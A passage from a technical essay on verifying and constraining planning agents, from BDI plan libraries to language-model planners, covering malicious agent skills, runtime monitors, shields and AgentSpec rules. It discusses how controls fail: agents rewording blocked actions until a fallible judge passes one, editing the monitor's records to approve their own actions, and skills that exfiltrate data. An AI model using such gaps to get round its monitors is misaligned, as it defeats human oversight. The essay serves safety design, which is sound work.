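If the other task's signal arrives after the test in the second line but before the wait in the third, the first task misses it and goes to sleep. The other task then waits forever for a reply. The usual fix is to make the test and the wait a critical section, a stretch of code that no other task can interrupt.

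NASA researchers had already found the same kind of error in related code. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they used the model checker SPIN in 1997 on the part of the Executive that managed locks. A task had to lock anything on the spacecraft before changing it, so that one task could not turn the camera on while another was turning it off. The researchers spent about 12 person-weeks turning 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model. SPIN took at most 20 seconds to check each version, and the checks led them to five errors, four of which depended on timing. One was in a task that watched for broken locks, which could miss a signal that arrived after it had checked for new signals but before it went to sleep.

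The researchers suggested a critical section there as well. But after the 1997 study ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight, and nobody checked it in the same way. More than 300 hours of system tests on the ground also did not reveal the error, because it appeared only if the signal arrived at exactly the wrong moment. The 1997 study found a mistake that programmers were likely to repeat, but its results applied only to the code it examined.

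After the failure, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the error without help from the engineers who had already diagnosed it. Within a weekend, one group picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and another modelled them and found the deadlock. This is weaker evidence for model checking than the 1997 result, because the team knew that something had gone wrong and roughly where, and recognised the pattern from two years earlier.

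A strict approval process can keep a known error in place. The engineers wrote a correction for the deadlock, but the mission team did not send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock seemed unlikely to happen again. The team had also become wary of late changes. A review board had rejected 18 of the 66 proposed changes, including 6 of the last 10, because each would have required another round of tests.

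The Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives that Friday with the uncorrected code. During this run, supporting software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, so the Remote Agent's record of the spacecraft was wrong for a while, but this time the error did no harm.

A rule about forbidden commands would not have prevented the deadlock, because the Remote Agent failed to issue a command it should have, rather than issuing a bad one. "The engine turns off by a certain time" is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, but a monitor that only blocks actions cannot enforce it. NASA had a cruder protection, a single command that could shut the Remote Agent off completely.

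A learned planner also needs ordinary code to carry out its plans, so it could deadlock in the same way. The Remote Agent was following a plan that came from a planner. By contrast, mistakes in a pre-written plan library don't affect an agent that writes its own plans, though it can make its own mistakes.

### Procedures written by strangers

Many language-model agents now use skills that other people have published. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts the agent can run. Like a library plan, it describes its purpose and steps. Unlike a BDI interpreter, a language model may interpret the steps loosely, and it can usually take other actions too. Studies of skills therefore provide little evidence of how well a library limits an agent, but they do show how well people can vet procedures when there are too many to read.

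For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, they examined 31,132 with a tool that combined fixed rules with a language model. The tool found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. The most common kinds let private data leave the user's computer or let a skill gain more access than its purpose required. About 5.2% had serious patterns that suggested bad intent.

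"Vulnerability" here covered malicious code, careless code, and anything risky that someone might exploit later. When the researchers compared the tool with human judgements, 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable, and it flagged 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. It also flagged 67.4% of the skills meant for security testing, many of which do alarming things for legitimate reasons.

Another 2026 study, *Context Matters* by Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, reached a much less worrying conclusion. The researchers gathered 238,180 skills and noted that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged from 6% to 46.8% of their listings. They took 2,887 cases in which a scanner had flagged a skill and checked whether the software project it came from explained what the skill did and seemed established. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

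These results conflict less than they seem to. A skill from a well-known project is probably not an attempt to steal, but it can still contain a careless mistake, which Liu and colleagues would have counted. Experts disagree even when they look only for malice. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 public skills that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious, and agreed with that finding on only 95.

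Yang and colleagues also tested six automatic detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best detector overall missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If it performed equally well on a marketplace of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, it would catch 93 of the malicious skills and miss 7. It would also flag about 624 harmless skills, so only about 13% of its warnings would be right. Users who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

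A detector that is more cautious about flagging skills gives fewer false alarms but misses more malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested two such services. They flagged only 82 and 4 of 4,000 harmless skills, but caught just 28.7% and 21.6% of the malicious ones.

Given these error rates, it makes sense to limit what a skill can do even after it has passed review. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found signs that half of 6,309 listed skills could run commands on the user's computer, and that 13% could reach passwords or other credentials. Skill authors can list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 skills had such a list, and 59% of those lists left something out. Even a complete list only names the tools the agent may use without asking the user first, and doesn't block the rest. A list that blocked every other tool would protect users from careless authors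 as well as malicious ones.

Reviewing skills one at a time also misses harm that comes from combining them. One skill might legitimately read private files and another legitimately send messages, but together they could send the files to a stranger. *SkillProbe* (2026) points out that the study by Liu and colleagues and its follow-up both excluded chains of several skills.

Review is useful only if the agent runs the version that the reviewer read. Some marketplaces list the address of a skill instead of storing a copy, so its contents can change after approval. Holzbauer and colleagues found that an outsider could have taken over seven abandoned projects, affecting 121 listed skills, including one with more than 1,000 installations. If the reviewer digitally signs the approved version, the agent can refuse any copy that differs from it. The agent will then also refuse security fixes until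 someone has reviewed and signed them. If the reviewer missed something harmful, the signature will still be valid.

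## What happens to the bound when the agent plans for itself

Designers can keep a plan library but give the agent more freedom. They can train a model to choose among the written plans, make the agent simulate a plan before starting it, let it search for a new sequence of actions when every plan has failed, or let it store new plans in the library. These changes add very different numbers of traces to T(L, I), the set of traces that library L and interpreter I allow, so they differ in how much of an earlier proof still holds.

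### Learned selection among written plans

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 works on BDI agents and similar agents. Several early systems used decision trees to predict from past runs whether a plan would succeed, and one group kept updating its tree while the agent worked. With such a tree, the airline agent might learn that one bank rejects most refunds at night and try the voucher first.

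The steps inside the plans stay the same, so every cancellation still follows a successful check. A proof still holds if it allowed for any choice among the applicable plans, but not if it relied on the order of the plans in the file. For example, "The agent never issues a voucher before trying a card on file" might have been true under the old order, but the tree can make it false.

Learned context conditions are riskier. NatBDI stores its beliefs as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to check whether they satisfy a plan's context condition. (Agiollo and Omicini list it as a system that generates plans, but *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* says it only selects them.) Suppose the airline's designer had moved the test for "not flown" from the body of `cancel_unflown` to its context condition. The model might wrongly treat a return flight on Sunday as evidence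 that the trip has not started, and the plan would run. When the test is in the body, the interpreter evaluates it exactly, so a misjudged context condition cannot bypass it.

A designer could also keep the written conditions and use the model only as an extra filter. The filter can't start a plan that the written condition rules out, but it can wrongly reject a plan that the condition allows. If it rejects every way of repaying R8, the run ends just after the cancellation. The airline's rule still holds, because cutting a run short does not add a cancellation. But a customer who would have received a voucher gets nothing, so a liveness property such as "every cancelled reservation eventually gets a refund" can fail even if it held without the filter.

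### Looking ahead within the library

Suppose the airline now offers vouchers only to customers who have an account. A customer with no account and no card on file asks to cancel R8. An ordinary BDI agent looks up the reservation, checks it, cancels it, and only then finds that no repayment plan applies.

An HTN planner would find this out before acting, and some BDI languages include one. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, describe a language with ordinary BDI goals, goals that name a state to bring about, and goals that call for planning. CANPlan, an extension of CAN, lets designers mark the points where the agent must look ahead. The instruction Plan(P) means that the agent may run P only if it can find a way to complete P. In de Silva's account of the rules, this comes down to the following:

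```
to take a real step of Plan(P):
    choose a possible first step of P, which leaves P' still to do
    simulate P' to the end, without recovering from failures
    if some choice can finish:   take that first step, continue with Plan(P')
    otherwise:                   do not act
```

The airline's designer could use it for the second half of the cancellation plan:

```
body:   look_up(R)
        check_flown(R)
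        test: the agent believes not_flown(R)
        Plan( cancel(R); achieve repay(R) )
```

For the customer with no card and no account, the agent simulates the cancellation, posts the goal `repay(R8)` in the simulation, and finds no applicable plan, so it never sends the real cancellation. The agent checks the airline's records outside the simulation because it can't predict what they will contain.

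Look-ahead is most useful when actions are irreversible, as they are here. De Silva also recommends it when actions use up important resources or take much longer to carry out than to simulate.

The agent still takes all its steps from written plans. Of the 25 runs counted earlier for a customer with two cards, 21 get past the cancellation, and only three of those reach a refund without a failed action. If every action works as described, look-ahead leaves only those three runs. The argument that a check precedes every cancellation still holds, because it depends on the text of the plan. An AJPF proof would have to be repeated, because the interpreter has changed.

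The designer can now also try to show that the agent never cancels a reservation it cannot refund. This requires a description of what each action needs and changes, which the library did not require. If the description says that a refund works for any card on file, but the bank rejects the card, the simulation was wrong and the customer may lose both the booking and the money. The agent simulates again before the refund, but by then it has already cancelled the reservation. The simulation also leaves out other people's actions, so someone could remove the card in the meantime. Results on HTN planning suggest that the search may never finish for some recursive libraries.

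### Planning from action descriptions

Look-ahead does not help an agent whose library has no suitable plan. *A Formal Approach to Embedding First-Principles Planning in BDI Agent Systems* (Xu, Bauters and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a household robot that finds a clothes rack overturned or a door unexpectedly blocked. The paper extends CAN so that the agent can pass a goal to a first-principles planner, which does not use the written plans.

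A goal reaches the planner in one of three ways. The designer can write a goal with no procedure attached, a rule can create such a goal when the agent's beliefs change, or the agent can pass on a goal for which its written procedure has failed. The last of these causes trouble for the airline. Suppose the designer gives each request a success condition, "the agent has cancelled and repaid R", and a failure condition, "the customer has withdrawn the request". The customer who has already flown the outbound half of R7 then asks to cancel:

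```
library:   look up R7, found; check R7, flown; test fails; no other plan
agent:     the goal is blocked, so pass it to the planner
planner:   cancel(R7), then refund(R7, card 1)
```

The planner's two steps meet the success condition, and the agent carries them out. A written test in the library had correctly blocked the plan, but the interpreter handles a blocked plan like any other failure. An agent that plans whenever its library fails will therefore also plan in the cases that such tests were meant to stop.

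Xu and colleagues criticise earlier systems for making designers decide where the agent may call a planner, because nobody can predict every point where the agent will need one. For safety, though, that restriction looks like an advantage. The airline could allow planning for lost luggage and forbid it for cancellations. It could also add "the agent believes the customer has flown part of R" to the failure condition, which would make the agent drop the goal for R7. That would guard against a cancellation under this goal, but not under other goals that might lead to one.

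A more general solution is to put the rule into the action description:

```
cancel(R)
    requires:      active(R) and not_flown(R)
    makes true:    cancelled(R)
    makes false:   active(R)
```

CAN runs an action only if the agent's beliefs satisfy the action's preconditions. If cancelling requires the belief `not_flown(R)` and only `check_flown` can add that belief, every cancellation follows a successful check, whatever sequence the planner produces. The airline's rule holds again, but proving it now means examining the action descriptions rather than the plans.

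The descriptions still allow many more traces than the library did. For R8 and two cards, there were 1,296 possible sequences of four actions. Here is how many remain as the descriptions become stricter, assuming that no action fails and every check returns "not flown":

| What limits the agent | Sequences of four actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,296 |
| Lookups, checks and cancellations need an active reservation, and refunds need a cancelled one | 81 |
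| A cancellation also needs an earlier successful check | 41 |
| A refund also needs the customer not to have been repaid | 32 |
| The written library | 3 |

Sixteen of the 32 sequences contain only lookups and checks, which are harmless. The gap matters more when the agent can act on every reservation the airline holds. If a manager gives the agent the goal "there is a free seat on Sunday's flight", the planner might check a stranger's reservation and then cancel it. This obeys the airline's rule and every description above. The library agent would never have done this, because in its library only a customer's request led to a cancellation. Nobody had stated that restriction as a rule, because the structure of the library enforced it. To keep the restriction, the designer has to notice it and write it down as another requirement.

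The planner can also take actions that no pre-written plan uses. For example, it could change a passenger's name if someone included that action in the descriptions.

All of this depends on accurate descriptions of what each action requires and changes. Ciatto and colleagues note that AgentSpeak does not include such descriptions, because its actions usually call other software whose effects are hard to specify. Detailed models take a lot of work to write and are often unavailable for environments that change quickly. Even a few errors in them may do disproportionate damage, because leaving out a requirement usually makes some plan shorter, and a planner that prefers short plans will tend to find that plan.

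Xu and colleagues prove that their agent completes a planned goal exactly when the planner finds a sequence that the agent can carry out to reach it. This shows that the planner and the BDI interpreter work together correctly, but it doesn't rule out harm along the way. The result also depends on whether the agent plans offline, finding a complete sequence before acting, or online, getting one action, taking it, and planning again from its new beliefs. Online planning handles change better, but the agent needs only one executable action to start, so it could cancel R8 and later find no way to repay it.

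An agent can also combine the two approaches. In an earlier framework by de Silva, Sardina and Padgham, described by Xu and colleagues, the planner can use whole goals from the library as steps alongside ordinary actions. If the airline's planner could use `cancel_booking(R)` as a step but not the bare action `cancel(R)`, every cancellation would still go through the written plan and its check. But the planner would choose the order of the goals, so it could call `repay` for a reservation that is still active, unless the description of `repay` forbids it.

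### Ranking generated plans by ethical rules

Sometimes every plan a planner can find breaks some rule. *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) presents a BDI agent that turns to generated plans only when its library fails. The designer ranks ethical principles by seriousness, and each generated plan comes with a list of the principles it would violate. The agent uses the ranking and these lists to choose the least bad plan.

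Suppose the airline has grounded a flight late at night and none of the agent's pre-written rebooking plans works. A planner produces two options, one that leaves the passenger at the airport without a bed and one that exceeds the airline's budget. If the designer has ranked stranding a passenger as more serious than overspending, the agent chooses the second.

The researchers used model checking to show that the agent chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical one available. This guarantee holds even though nobody has seen the plans in advance, but it covers only the choice and doesn't limit what the plans contain. If the planner's output omits that a plan strands someone, the agent will rank that plan too highly. If every option is terrible, the agent will choose a terrible one and still satisfy the guarantee. The airline might prefer the agent to stop and call a person, but the agent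 can choose that only if somebody has included it as an option.

### Generating procedures that people can read

A planner can also produce a procedure with conditions and loops. Such a procedure might serve many customers, and someone could read it before the agent uses it. Meneguzzi, Fraga Pereira and Oren (2025), in *Generalised BDI Planning*, present GePetto, a BDI agent with no plan library. Its planner writes a single program to solve a set of related problems. In their factory example, one program moves different numbers of blocks between machines and conveyor belts. The agent applies the program to its current beliefs to get an ordinary sequence of actions. If the sequence fails, the agent tries to get another from the same program before planning again.

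In two test scenarios, chosen so that one program could serve several goals, GePetto called its planner less often and achieved more goals than an agent with a conventional planner. The design could also make review easier, since a person could read one program instead of thousands of separate plans. But the published reasoning cycle has no review step between planning and acting, so the airline would have to add one.

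A reviewer would need to know how GePetto runs these programs. When it works out the sequence of actions, it skips any action whose requirements are false and moves on to the next line. Take this program for a group booking:

```
for each reservation R in the group:
    cancel(R)
    refund(R, voucher)
```

If one passenger has already flown, the requirement for `cancel` is not met and the program goes on to the refund. Unless `refund` separately requires a cancelled reservation, that passenger gets a voucher and keeps the booking. GePetto's planning model also assumes that the agent can observe every relevant fact and that each action has a single predictable effect. Neither is true of an airline agent that has to ask whether a customer has flown.

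Designers can give the planner a partly written program, called a plan sketch, and let it fill in the rest. Meneguzzi and colleagues use sketches to speed up planning. The airline could use one to keep the check in place, as long as the planner can't add another cancellation elsewhere.

Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, generates the whole library before the agent runs. ATL is a logic for stating what a group of agents can bring about whatever everyone else does. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F φ means that the group A has a strategy that eventually makes φ true, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (φ U ψ) means that it has one that keeps φ true until ψ becomes true. The airline could combine them:

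```
⟨⟨agent, bank⟩⟩ ( ¬cancelled(R8)  U  ( checked(R8) ∧ ⟨⟨agent, bank⟩⟩ F repaid(R8) ) )
```

Here `checked` means that a check has returned "not flown". The formula requires a strategy that leaves R8 alone until the check succeeds and then gets the customer repaid. Including the bank in the group makes explicit the assumption that it will cooperate. ATL treats anyone outside the group as an opponent. If the designer left out the bank, and the bank could reject every refund, there would be no strategy and therefore no plan.

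Léveillé's tool, ATLantis, gives the formula and a model of the environment to a model checker, then turns the strategies it finds into AgentSpeak plans. Checking these formulas can be too slow while the agents are working, so the tool does it in advance for every combination of facts the agents might not know. In a small game, two agents start at random positions on a grid and must dig up a treasure together, with only one attempt each. They succeeded using the generated plans.

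The result is again a fixed library that people can read and check before use. But it is only as good as the model of the environment, and Léveillé's treatment of uncertainty weakens the guarantee further. When an agent cannot tell two situations apart, Léveillé counts a formula as true if each situation has a winning action, even if the actions differ. An airline agent that did not know whether a customer had flown could then have two applicable plans, one that cancels and one that refuses, and no way to tell which was wrong.

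### Storing new plans in the library

If the agent stores a plan it generated instead of discarding it after one use, the plan remains available for later customers. Adding any plan to the library can affect what an earlier proof covered, even if people wrote the new plan. De Silva, for example, shows how to bring methods written for HTN planners into a BDI library. These methods can include conditions that must hold between steps, such as that the customer must not fly between the check and the cancellation. The agent is guaranteed to respect these constraints if it runs the imported methods with look-ahead. Without look-ahead, the guarantee requires restrictions on the methods.

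Ciatto and colleagues have a language model write the new plans. When the agent has no applicable plan for a goal, it can send the model a description of its goals, beliefs, actions and existing plans, then add the model's output to the library. A programmer can instead write an explicit instruction to generate a plan. The model may invent goals and beliefs but may use only actions that the agent already has. If a new goal has no plan, the agent can call the model again when it reaches that goal.

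Ciatto and colleagues tested plan generation in a simulated grid where an agent had to find its way home with no pre-written plans. Each of four models had five attempts. GPT-4.1 succeeded in all five, Claude 3.7 in three, DeepSeek V3 in two and Gemini 2.5 Pro in one. These models date from early 2025 and the samples are tiny, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. A more lasting lesson is that an agent can complete its task with plans that misuse parts of the library, which a test that measures only success would miss. GPT-4.1's plans misused an existing goal about once per attempt, even though the agent always got home. The researchers leave verification of the generated plans to future work.

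Suppose a customer asks the airline for a refund without mentioning a cancellation, and the library has no plan for the resulting goal, `get_refund(R)`. A model could reasonably write either of these:

```
PLAN refund_a
  event:    new goal get_refund(R)
  context:  the agent believes R is a reservation
  body:     achieve cancel_booking(R)

PLAN refund_b
  event:    new goal get_refund(R)
  context:  the agent believes the return flight is in the future
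  body:     cancel(R)
            achieve repay(R)
```

The first plan passes the work to `cancel_unflown`, so the check still takes place. The second cancels directly, so after it is added to the library, the old proof that every path to a cancellation passes through a check no longer holds. The plan also stays in the library, so any later customer who asks for a refund may get it.

The event that a new plan handles affects how much of the old proof needs redoing. No existing plan posts `get_refund`, so a plan for it doesn't change individual runs of the old goals, although its steps may interleave with theirs. But a new plan for `repay` would affect every cancellation. Ciatto and colleagues also mention that stored plans can bloat a library and conflict with the original ones.

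The airline could keep its proof by restricting what a generated plan may contain. A simple program could reject any new plan that uses the action `cancel` directly, so the model would have to use `cancel_booking`. The program would also have to reject plans that change the belief `not_flown`, because the plan format that Ciatto and colleagues suggest includes instructions to add, remove and update information. A generated plan running alongside `cancel_unflown` could therefore overwrite the result of the check just before the test. With both restrictions, and no other code that can cancel a reservation or change that belief, the airline's rule would hold for every plan the model might write. The rule against cancelling a stranger's reservation would need separate protection.

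This kind of screening works only if the plan is in a language that a program can parse. Agiollo and Omicini found that 62 of the 98 works they surveyed used machine learning for planning, and that 51 of those generated plans. Many relied on language models that wrote plans as ordinary text, and only a few produced plans in a rigorous symbolic form. The survey includes many agents that were not designed as BDI systems, so it describes language-model agents at least as much as the BDI tradition. Agiollo and Omicini conclude that most plans from language models are hard to verify. If a plan reads "sort out the customer's booking and return the money", a program can't search it for a forbidden cancellation, because the model interprets "sort out" only when the agent reaches that step.

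## Enforcing the same safety rules on a learned planner

A generated plan, however vague, affects a reservation only when the agent sends a call such as `cancel(R7)` to the booking system, and a runtime monitor can check that call. A guarantee concerns the traces of the whole system, including the monitor, so a learned planner can have some of a plan library's guarantees even though nobody can read a neural network the way a reviewer reads a plan.

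### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits of a monitor that sees each step a program is about to take and can stop the program, but has no other information about it. Such a monitor judges one run at a time, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares different runs. It does not know what steps will follow, so it has to stop a run as soon as the steps so far are unacceptable, even if later steps would have corrected the problem. It can also reject a run only after finitely many steps, so every violation must be detectable at a definite point in the run. Any rule that fits these limits is a safety property, so such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

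Schneider describes monitors as automata, which consist of states and rules for moving between them. One example has two states and forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The airline's rule also needs only two states for each reservation:

```
state "unchecked" (start)
    check_flown(R7) returns "not flown"   →  go to "checked"
    cancel(R7)                            →  no move possible: block
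    anything else                         →  stay

state "checked"
    anything                              →  stay
```

The faulty generated plan for R7 looks up the reservation and then cancels it. The automaton is still in the "unchecked" state when the cancellation arrives, so the monitor blocks it. Schneider's monitor would shut the program down. Returning an error instead and letting the agent continue would not change which rules a monitor can enforce.

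No automaton of this kind can enforce "every cancelled reservation eventually gets a refund", because the monitor can only stop the agent, not make it pay. Later researchers gave monitors more power. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes monitors that can insert or suppress actions, and monitors with advance information about what the program might do. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), edit automata, which can insert and suppress actions, can enforce some liveness properties.

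These extra powers are less useful when actions are irreversible. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives. A monitor that must allow or block the payment immediately cannot do this. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks it, it also stops valid runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

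A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as "the refund goes out within seven days", because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider noticed this problem, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made it precise by separating actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because the violation happens when time passes without a delivery.

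### Transferring a library's guarantee to any planner

Suppose someone has shown that every trace of the airline's library obeys the rule P, or T(L, I) ⊆ P. A monitor can extend that result to any planner. After a history h of actions and answers, it allows an action a only if

h followed by a is the beginning of some trace in T(L, I)

The history starts empty, and an empty history is the beginning of every library trace. After each action the monitor allows, the history is still the beginning of some library trace. The same is true after each answer from the booking system, as long as the library's traces cover every answer the system can give. The allowed actions therefore always form the beginning of an approved library trace.

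If P is a safety property, that beginning cannot contain a violation, because no continuation can repair a violation and the approved trace, which has the same beginning, obeys P. This holds for any planner, including a language model, a random number generator or an attacker.

The planner does not inherit all of the library's guarantees. It can cancel R8 and then stop, so a liveness property that holds for the library may fail for the planner. Stopping may also make it miss a deadline, since some rules can be broken just by time passing.

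The argument also removes most of the reason to use a planner. For R8 and two cards, if no action fails, the monitor allows only a lookup first, then only a check, then only a cancellation. At the fourth step, the planner can choose card 1, card 2 or a voucher. In this sequence, it is a plan selector with one real decision to make. It also chooses which reservation to start on, and the monitor has no basis for blocking a wrong choice.

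If every check returns "not flown", a monitor that enforces only the rule allows 776 of the 1,296 sequences of four actions for R8, while the library allows 3. With this monitor, a planner could check several of a customer's reservations before deciding which to cancel, even if nobody had written a procedure for that. It could also refund R8 four times without cancelling it.

The airline can close such gaps with more rules. Schneider points out that several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once. One monitor could require a cancellation before any refund, and another could allow only one refund per reservation. Each rule blocks some bad plans without otherwise restricting the planner, but someone has to think of the rule first.

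### Rules with triggers: AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, provide a small language for writing such rules for language-model agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. The airline's rule might look like this:

```
rule @check_before_cancel
trigger cancel
check !has_successful_check
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is an event, such as an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings or the end of its task. When the agent proposes a cancellation, AgentSpec evaluates the condition and, if it is true, carries out the response. The exclamation mark means "not". `has_successful_check` is a test that someone has to program. Here, it searches the agent's earlier calls and their results.

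Besides stopping the agent, a rule can require the user's approval, trigger a different action, or have a language model reconsider. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may later have a colleague called Bob, so the rule requires confirmation unless the recipient is a family member. Having a language model reconsider is a weaker safeguard, because the model may still go ahead with the action.

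In its developers' tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and all traffic violations in the driving scenarios, with delays of milliseconds. Some unsafe code still ran, even though the rules run deterministically, because a rule can stop only the dangerous commands that its trigger and condition recognise, and there are many ways to write a program that deletes files.

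Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules. For the household robots, 95.56% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazardous actions. The rules o1 wrote for driving prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios. Newer models would probably do better, but even a reliable monitor can't enforce a rule that the model left out.

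### What the monitor needs

A monitor must detect every way of taking the action it controls. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, including ways "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. The airline's agent might have a general database-editing tool that could cancel a reservation by changing its status, without a call to `cancel`. The agent also must not be able to change the monitor's records. If it can write to the file listing successful checks, it can approve its own cancellations.

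The monitor also needs facts it can determine exactly. Ray gives the example of an assistant with access to email and payments. A program can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient by adding up the amounts, and "send nothing after the user revokes access" by recording the revocation. But enforcing "never email personal information to someone who isn't on the approved list" requires recognising personal information, which takes a judge that can be wrong, such as a language model.

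If the judge can make mistakes, the guarantee is only statistical. Lowering the judge's threshold for raising an alarm catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions. Ray shows that for a single decision, the information available to the judge determines the best possible trade-off between these errors, so no wrapper using the same information can do better. Calibration on past examples can limit the rate of missed violations, but only if future violations resemble past ones. Even then, meeting the limit sometimes requires blocking every action.

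Blocking also changes what the agent does next. If a judge misses 2% of violations and an agent rewords a blocked email ten times, the chance that at least one version gets through is about 18%, assuming the judge's errors are independent. Ray therefore warns that tests on recorded runs, where nothing was blocked, may not predict how the agent and monitor behave together.

Finally, the monitor has to keep up with the agent. The two-state automaton needs almost no computation, but a monitor that compares each action with a whole library can need a lot of it. Checking a finished sequence of actions against a set of HTN methods is NP-complete, and *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that this holds even if the methods contain no recursion and the actions have no preconditions or effects. When steps can come in any order, several tasks might account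 for the same action, and a checker may have to try many ways of matching actions to tasks. If every method puts its steps in a fixed order, the check takes only polynomial time.

Monitoring is harder because the sequence is unfinished. The monitor has to determine whether any continuation would complete an approved plan. Behnke and colleagues prove that this problem is only semi-decidable in general, because before the first action it is the same as determining whether the methods allow any plan. The monitor might therefore run forever without reaching an answer.

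Designers can avoid the problem by blocking more than necessary. As Schneider notes, ruling out additional runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor can refuse any action it has not approved within a second. Using a simplified list of traces is safe for the same reason, but it can block actions the agent needs. If the airline's monitor accepted only complete plans without failed steps, it would block the second refund attempt after the bank rejected the first. The customer would lose both the booking and the money, even though the agent had followed the rule about checks.

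### When blocking the last step is too late

Even a monitor that observes everything can intervene too late to prevent a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff. If the monitor intervenes only at the edge, the car cannot stop in time. The monitor has to slow the car down much earlier, while the car is still obeying the rule against driving over the edge.

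Control engineers had worked on a related problem since the 1980s, when Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control. A supervisor monitors a system such as a production line and can prevent some events, such as a machine starting, but not others, such as a breakdown. The aim is to find the least restrictive supervisor that keeps the system within its specification whichever uncontrollable events occur.

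A shield applies this idea to a learned planner. It treats safety as a game in which the agent picks actions, the environment picks what happens in response, and the agent loses if a violation ever occurs. A program solves the game in advance by working backwards from the violations to find the positions from which the agent can always avoid losing. The shield then keeps the agent in those positions.

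A small version of this game is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the airline's payment system closes at night, and every cancelled reservation must be refunded by closing time. On each turn, the agent either waits, cancels R8 or attempts a refund. Assume the bank may reject the first refund attempt but always accepts the second.

With no turns left, an unpaid cancellation is a violation. With one turn left, the agent is safe only if the bank has already used up its one rejection, since otherwise the last attempt might fail. With two turns left, the agent can recover from a rejection if it attempts the refund immediately. Continuing backwards gives the whole solution:

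| Turns left | R8 still active | Cancelled, no refund rejected yet | Cancelled, one refund rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Violation | Violation |
| 1 | Do not cancel | Violation may be unavoidable | Refund now |
| 2 | Do not cancel | Refund now | Refund or wait |
| 3 or more | May cancel | Refund or wait | Refund or wait |

Cancelling uses up a turn, so the agent needs at least three turns left when it cancels. The shield blocks later cancellations, even though cancelling breaks no rule at that moment.

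In the positions marked "refund now", waiting is unsafe, so the shield has to send the refund itself if the planner does nothing. A monitor that could only block actions could not send the refund, so it could enforce this rule only by blocking every cancellation, however early in the day. The shield's ability to act therefore lets it enforce some deadlines without preventing useful work.

Alshiekh and colleagues designed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. One of their examples is a controller for a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and bring the tank to its limit. The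 game for this tank has 602 positions.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or it can let the learner choose freely and replace unsafe choices. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds enforce the specification regardless of how the learner works or how much it has learned. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if allowing it could lead to an unavoidable violation in some environment that fits the designer's description. In general, the shield has to stay in place after training, since the learner may still choose unsafe actions.

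The proof holds only if the designer's description of the environment, which can be crude, includes everything the environment might do. If the bank's system went down and rejected every refund, R8 could end the day unpaid despite the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues count any run that departs from the description as a win for the shield, so their proof does not guarantee safety in such runs.

### MENTOR: from a staff manual to a shield

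Companies rarely have a formal specification, but many have manuals that tell staff how to do a job. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, build shields for language-model agents from such manuals. Their running example is a manual for booking business trips:

- Check the distance before booking anything.
- Do not book a flight for a trip of less than 500 km.
- Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

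A language model first translates the manual into linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. With some names shortened, the first two rules for a trip from x to y become:

```
¬( book_train(x,y) ∨ book_flight(x,y) )  W  check_distance(x,y)

□ ( under_500km(x,y)  →  □ ¬book_flight(x,y) )
```

As in the platoon's lane-change rule, W means "unless". The agent may not make a booking unless it has checked the distance first. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not allow a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

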